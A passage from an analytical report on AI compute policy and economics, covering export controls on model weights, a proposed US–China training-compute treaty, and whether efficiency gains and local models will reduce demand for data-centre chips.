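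Such a control could help protect the strongest teacher models, but like the state laws with the same threshold, it would probably not have covered GPT-5. Weights are also much easier to move than chips. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The rule also covered only closed models, so it wouldn't have affected the models people download to their laptops.

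#### China's draft technology list

China has proposed export controls of its own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies. The draft covers companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not foreigners who use Chinese models through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

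The exemption matters more for small hardware than the list does, because many of the best models for laptops are Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. Under the exemption, existing models can keep spreading, even to people who would misuse them in the ways China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent. Stricter licensing could slow new releases, but Chinese companies would lose users abroad, and developers elsewhere could turn to American open models such as Inkling.

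#### A treaty that also limits research

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the most far-reaching proposal, a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²² FLOP. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify, including work on more efficient training.

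Without the research ban, better methods would make the cap less effective. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a developer who stayed within the 10²⁴ FLOP limit could in two years get results that take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today.

Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but they could retrain a model like Inkling 2 Mini in 58 days. A small unmonitored group could therefore still improve laptop models, even if doing so broke the treaty. The United States and China would also have to accept intrusive inspections while each is tightening export controls. Both would give up much of the benefit of better AI, which is hard to justify for anyone who thinks the danger of superintelligence is small or distant.

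The ban on research would be the hardest part to enforce. Patel and Han measured six years of progress in training methods using runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, each of which a single H100 could finish in about seven hours. Inspectors looking for large clusters would not notice such work. Governments would have to watch researchers and restrict what they publish, which is much more intrusive than requiring a licence to export a chip.

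## What efficiency gains mean for forecasts of hardware demand

Some people argue that forecasts of demand for chips are too high because AI is becoming more efficient. Efficiency gains could reduce demand for data-centre chips by cutting the computing each task takes, or by letting people run their tasks on phones and laptops they already own. The size of either reduction depends on how much more people use AI when it gets cheaper.

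### The rebound effect

When a resource becomes cheaper to use, people usually use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect, and the extra use normally cancels part of the saving. In the stronger case, the Jevons paradox, the extra use exceeds the saving, so total consumption rises. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this in 1865, when Britain was burning more coal even though its steam engines needed less for the same work.

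The size of the effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, e. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the number of tasks by about 0.5%. If both the cost and the computing per task fall by a factor g, people run g^e times as many tasks, and each takes 1/g as much computing:

change in total computing = g^e ÷ g = g^(e − 1)

For a tenfold gain in efficiency (g = 10):

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total computing |
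|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as many | stays the same |
| 1.5 | 32 times as many | 3.2 times as much |

With no rebound in demand, a tenfold efficiency gain would save 90% of the computing. An elasticity of demand of 0.5 would cancel about a quarter of that saving, and an elasticity above 1 would cancel all of it.

The formula assumes that each task stays the same, although people may ask for longer reasoning or find new uses. It also assumes a constant elasticity, but someone who already uses AI for every email won't write more emails because the price halves again. And it covers only inference with language models. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing goes to uses outside the top laboratories, probably including recommender systems and image generation, which small reasoning models don't replace. The formula also leaves out training,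 where developers tend to use efficiency gains to build better models.

Prices can also fall for reasons other than efficiency. Cheaper chips and thinner profit margins make a task cheaper without reducing the computing it takes. If the price falls by a factor p and the computing per task by a smaller factor g, the result is:

change in total computing = p^e ÷ g

### How fast prices are falling

*The Price of Progress* separates these causes. Its researchers collected token prices from April 2024 to late 2025 and multiplied each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a test, so longer reasoning raised a model's cost. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

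The cost fell 5- to 10-fold a year on science and mathematics questions. To isolate the gain from better methods, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them. They divided the fall in these models' prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of about threefold a year.

How fast costs fell varied widely with the level of ability. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The study had only 21 prices from 19 models for software engineering, too few to rule out the possibility that there was no progress.

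With p between 5 and 10 and g = 3, total computing rises if the elasticity is above roughly 0.5 to 0.7:

- Price falls 10-fold: break-even e = log 3 ÷ log 10 = 0.48.
- Price falls 5-fold: break-even e = log 3 ÷ log 5 = 0.68.

Spending, however, rises only if e is above 1. Cheaper AI could therefore increase how much computing data centres do while reducing what customers spend on it. A forecast of chip demand could then be right in FLOP but too high in dollars.

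#### Later estimates

Newer studies differ on how fast the cost has fallen. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and finds that it fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models scored 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

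Prices fall fastest when a score is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from lower profit margins and doesn't reduce the computing needed. In a comment on the article, Nils H. Lehr raised the related problem that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss.

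Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices adjusted for model ability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year, with a range of 10% to 59%. Zhu used 21,024 posted prices from across the market. Average posted prices rose slightly between January 2025 and July 2026, so the whole fall in adjusted prices came from new models that offered more for similar money. Adjusted prices showed no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026.

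The gap between 13-fold and 40% comes partly from what the studies measure. Roodman and Bye follow a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, while Zhu tracks the price per token across the whole range of models on sale. Most companies probably fall between the two. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and couldn't establish a decline, but the data covered few of the cheapest models, so this result doesn't refute the faster estimate.

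### How much work could move to local devices

*Intelligence Per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for the second route. The study tested more than 20 local models, defined as those with no more than 20 billion active parameters, on about a million requests that each needed only one reply. About half were real ChatGPT conversations, and most of the rest were reasoning problems.

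For 88.7% of the requests, there was at least one local model that could handle them. The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, could handle 71.3%, up from 23.2% for the best local model of 2023 and 48.7% for the best of 2024.

The 88.7% figure is generous. It assumes that something picks the right model for each request, and with 20 models to choose from, lucky guesses can raise the figure. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with ten options, there would be an 88% chance that at least one got it right. The figure is close to the simple average of the results on the study's four collections, two of which are multiple-choice, so multiple-choice questions may carry half the weight in the figure even though they made up only 4% of the set.

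The 71.3% figure is more realistic, though not for most laptops. gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion total parameters, so it takes up about 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter, twice the memory of the best-equipped MacBook Air. Qwen3-14B would fit on that laptop and handled about 60% of the requests. Qwen3-4B would fit on a phone and handled about 50%.

#### The 77% saving

Saad-Falcon and colleagues then simulated a day with 80.2 million requests. A router sent each request either to one of four small models on Apple's M4 Max chip or to Qwen3-235B on a data-centre chip:

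| Router | Computing saved | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| 80% accurate | 61.8% | 64.3% |
| 60% accurate | 46.7% | 48.4% |

When the imperfect routers made a mistake, the simulation always sent the request to the large model, so these mistakes never lowered answer quality. A real router would also leave some hard requests with a model that gets them wrong.

The savings are relative to a baseline that sends every request to the large model, but a data centre can also send easy requests to a small one. Most of the saving in computing comes from using smaller models, wherever they run. Cheap data-centre models such as GPT-6 Luna already offer this saving, and their operators can also batch many users' requests.

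#### Agent work

The study's largest omission is agent work. In a summary, Saad-Falcon and colleagues say they left out tool use, long planning and long documents, where local models trail by up to 45 percentage points. They also cite OpenAI's finding that 77% of ChatGPT requests are for practical guidance, information or writing, but the share of computing those requests use can be very different.

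As an illustration, suppose 990 of every 1,000 requests are chats with 300-token answers and ten are agent tasks of 150,000 tokens, about what Inkling 2 Mini used per task on the Intelligence Index:

- Chats: 990 × 300 ≈ 0.3 million tokens.
- Agent tasks: 10 × 150,000 = 1.5 million tokens.

Moving every chat to a laptop would remove 99% of the requests but only 17% of the tokens. The compute savings would be even smaller if the agent tasks used larger models.

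Even a large one-off saving would not last long at current growth rates. If the computing needed for AI grew 2.5-fold a year, demand would return to its original level about 19 months after a 77% cut. Demand would stay down for longer only if local models kept taking over a larger share of the work, as they did from 2023 to 2025.

#### Efficiency per watt

Local chips also used energy less efficiently. Running the same Qwen3 models, Nvidia's B200 gave 1.4 times as much accuracy per watt as the M4 Max. Accuracy per joule, which also accounts for how long an answer takes, was 1.6 to 2.3 times as high on the B200 across Qwen3 and gpt-oss models. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute this to the data-centre chip's faster memory and specialised units for AI arithmetic. A laptop chip has to handle many kinds of work within tight limits on heat and power.

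The per-watt figures look doubtful, however. Dividing each model's accuracy by its accuracy per watt implies that the M4 Max drew about 350 watts, but the lowest power rating among the study's systems is 145 watts. If the Apple chip drew that little, it would have come out ahead on accuracy per watt. But the study ran one request at a time, whereas a busy data centre batches its requests and so probably does use less energy per answer than the Apple chip.

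Saad-Falcon and colleagues compare the present to the shift from mainframes to personal computers, which happened once small machines were good enough for their users' needs. The comparison is reasonable for simple requests, but personal computers didn't end the growth of central computing, because people soon used them to reach websites and services that ran in data centres.

The amount of hardware involved also favours data centres. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's AI chips total more than the equivalent of 15 million H100s. That is about 800,000 servers with eight B200s each. If each server can generate as many tokens as 2,500 MacBook Airs, replacing them all would take two billion laptops running day and night. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because many of those chips do other work, such as training.

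### Nvidia after DeepSeek

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value. Investors reasoned that if a Chinese company could train a frontier-level model for a few million dollars, AI companies would need far fewer chips.

Prices fell, as predicted. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the price per token of reasoning models went from 83 times that of ordinary models to about half within two quarters, and attributes the drop to competition from R1.

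Chip sales kept rising anyway. Nvidia's financial year ended the day before the crash, which makes the comparison easy. Its data-centre revenue, as compiled by Epoch AI, was:

| Period | Data-centre revenue | At a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $47.5 billion |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $115.3 billion |
| February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $175.2 billion |

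Nvidia earned more in the nine months after the crash than in the whole year before it. Its growth slowed from 143% to a yearly rate of 52%, and customers had ordered some of the chips sold in those nine months before R1 appeared. But the largest cloud companies kept raising their budgets long afterwards. Their capital spending rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI projected $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion for 2027.

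Sales might have grown even faster without DeepSeek, but this evidence counts strongly against the prediction that a sudden gain in efficiency would make chip sales fall.

### Chip supply and token demand in 2026

Growth in chip sales has slowed since 2023. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations.

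Capacity to run AI models has grown faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that capacity for agent work rose 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power rose 2.6-fold. The world's chips could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work per unit of computing power as a year earlier.

Demand seems to have grown faster still. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's supply, could write with Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model:

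| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Typical use | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | General requests | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | Long agent sessions | 500 million |

Epoch AI based its estimate of demand on reports of heavy users. Meta's employees averaged around a million output tokens a day, and Apple gave some engineers a budget large enough to buy 25 million a day from Kimi. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day all used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second.

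Supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and the number of tokens that AI companies process about 10-fold. If both rates held, demand would overtake the 6 billion tokens per second available for coding agents in:

time = log(supply ÷ demand) ÷ log(10 ÷ 3.4)

The high estimate of demand gives about five months, and the low estimate gives a little over three years. For long sessions, the high estimate was already eight times the supply.

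Epoch AI calls these figures highly uncertain. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small models. If people are moving to smaller models, growth in tokens overstates growth in demand for chips. Epoch AI expects everyday users to switch to smaller models when capacity runs short, leaving the largest models for coding and other valuable work. That would support part of the argument from efficiency, but these small models would still mostly run in data centres.

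By November, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). During a shortage, efficiency gains don't reduce chip sales, because any capacity they free goes to waiting customers. They would start to reduce sales only once companies had met that backlog.

#### The fall in chip shares in late 2026

Chip shares fell again in October and November 2026, when the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres.

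Efficiency could still matter to the second of those worries, though none of them was that laptops would replace data centres. If prices fall quickly and the elasticity of demand is below 1, AI companies earn less as their products improve, and they may struggle to pay for their chips even if customers keep them fully in use. But share prices reflect expectations, so a fall of a quarter in an index after a long rise is weak evidence of how many chips companies are buying.

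### Cheaper use, longer reasoning and new uses

It is tempting to treat all this growth as a rebound. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post, argues that cheaper AI leads to more spending on it, citing the Jevons paradox. In terms of the formula, that requires an elasticity above 1, which the growth figures can't establish. If falling prices had caused the whole tenfold rise in tokens, the elasticity would be:

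e = log(growth in use) ÷ log(fall in price)

| Yearly fall in price | Source | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Roodman and Bye | 0.9 |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress*, low end | 1.4 |
| 1.7-fold (40%) | Zhu | 4.5 |

The answer ranges from a partial rebound to an enormous one, depending on the price estimate. All three figures are also probably too high, because tokens can grow for reasons that have little to do with price:

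tokens = number of tasks × tokens per task

Longer reasoning raises the second factor. On the Jetson board, a reasoning model wrote 13 times as many tokens per question as the ordinary model with the same design. If every user switched to the reasoning model within a year, total tokens would grow more than tenfold even if the number of questions stayed the same. *The Price of Progress* found the same pattern in costs. The price of a given score fell quickly, but the cost of running a whole test on current models stayed flat or rose because developers had moved to larger models and longer reasoning traces.

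Agents raise hardware demand further. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of an industry talk, puts a typical agent task at 20 to 100 turns, each a separate call to the model. The model also has to process more earlier text as the task goes on. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips generate 40 times fewer tokens per second in long agent sessions than in general use.

New uses can grow much faster than prices fall. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. A 13-fold yearly fall in price is about 19% a month, so falling prices could explain the doubling only if the elasticity of demand were above 3. More likely, the agents had become able to do work they couldn't do before. These researchers also don't pay for their own tokens, so they may respond to prices less than ordinary customers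 do.

The causes are hard to separate completely, since few people would run a 100-turn agent at 2023 prices. Estimating the elasticity properly would require a case in which one model's price changed but its abilities didn't, and data on how many tasks people then gave it.

The distinction matters for forecasts because the causes could fade at different times. A rebound should weaken when prices stop falling or when people run out of simple requests. Growth from longer reasoning could partly reverse if developers train models to write shorter reasoning traces, as Bondarenko and colleagues did for models that run on phones. Growth from new uses depends on how quickly models improve at long tasks, where small models are weakest. If new uses are the main cause, better small models will do little to slow growth for now.

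### Forecasts that allow for efficiency

Forecasts differ in whether they account for the effect of efficiency on demand. In its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) included a high-efficiency case, in which better software, chips and buildings reduce the electricity that data centres use. Data centres would need about 970 terawatt-hours in 2035 in this case, around a fifth less than the 1,200 in the IEA's main case. The IEA assumes the same demand for digital services in both cases, so it doesn't model a rebound, in which efficiency gains increase demand. The report also forecasts electricity use, not hardware purchases, and more efficient chips can cut a data centre's electricity use without cutting the number of chips its operator buys.

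The consulting firm McKinsey, cited by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, gives a range for spending on data centres by 2030, from $5.2 trillion if growth is constrained to $7.9 trillion if it accelerates. The top figure is about 1.5 times the bottom one, which is narrow considering how little anyone knows about the elasticity. Suppose computing per task falls threefold a year for four years, or 81-fold in all, and prices fall by the same amount:

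- Elasticity 0.9: 81^(−0.1) = 0.64, so total computing falls by 36%.
- Elasticity 1.1: 81^0.1 = 1.55, so total computing rises by 55%.

A difference of 0.2 in the elasticity, far smaller than the disagreement between the estimates above, changes the result by a factor of 2.4.

Other forecasts start from supply. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* looked at bottlenecks in chip production and projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025 to December 2027. The 2.6-fold growth that Li measured is slightly faster. Such a forecast is too high only if buyers want fewer chips than manufacturers can make, which hasn't happened so far.

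A shortage of chips could turn into a glut if cheap models turn out to be good enough for most agent work and companies can't find useful work for all the agents the chips could run. This could happen even if no tasks move to laptops, and it is probably the best argument that forecasts are too high. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once with frontier models, which would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. With cheaper models, the same chips could run almost 2 billion agents. Stewart calls it an open question whether there will be demand for so many.

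### What would show that local devices are displacing data centres

Falling chip sales alone wouldn't show that local models are displacing data-centre work, since companies might also buy fewer chips because they lack money, electricity or building permits. Growing use of local models wouldn't show it either, because people may use them for tasks they would never have sent to a data centre. The clearest evidence would come from comparing similar people before and after some of them get a capable local model, for example through an update that reaches only newer phones. If those users then sent fewer requests to data centres than the others, the local model would have displaced some of that work. The comparison should measure tokens and model sizes as well as requests, since the first requests to move are likely to be those that need the least computation.

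Across the whole market, displacement should reduce the use of data-centre chips for everyday chat while total use of AI keeps growing. Rental prices for chips should also fall, especially for the older chips that mainly serve small models. AI companies hold most of this information and publish little of it. Displacement would need laptops and graphics cards to get cheaper, but in 2026 data centres' demand for memory made them more expensive.
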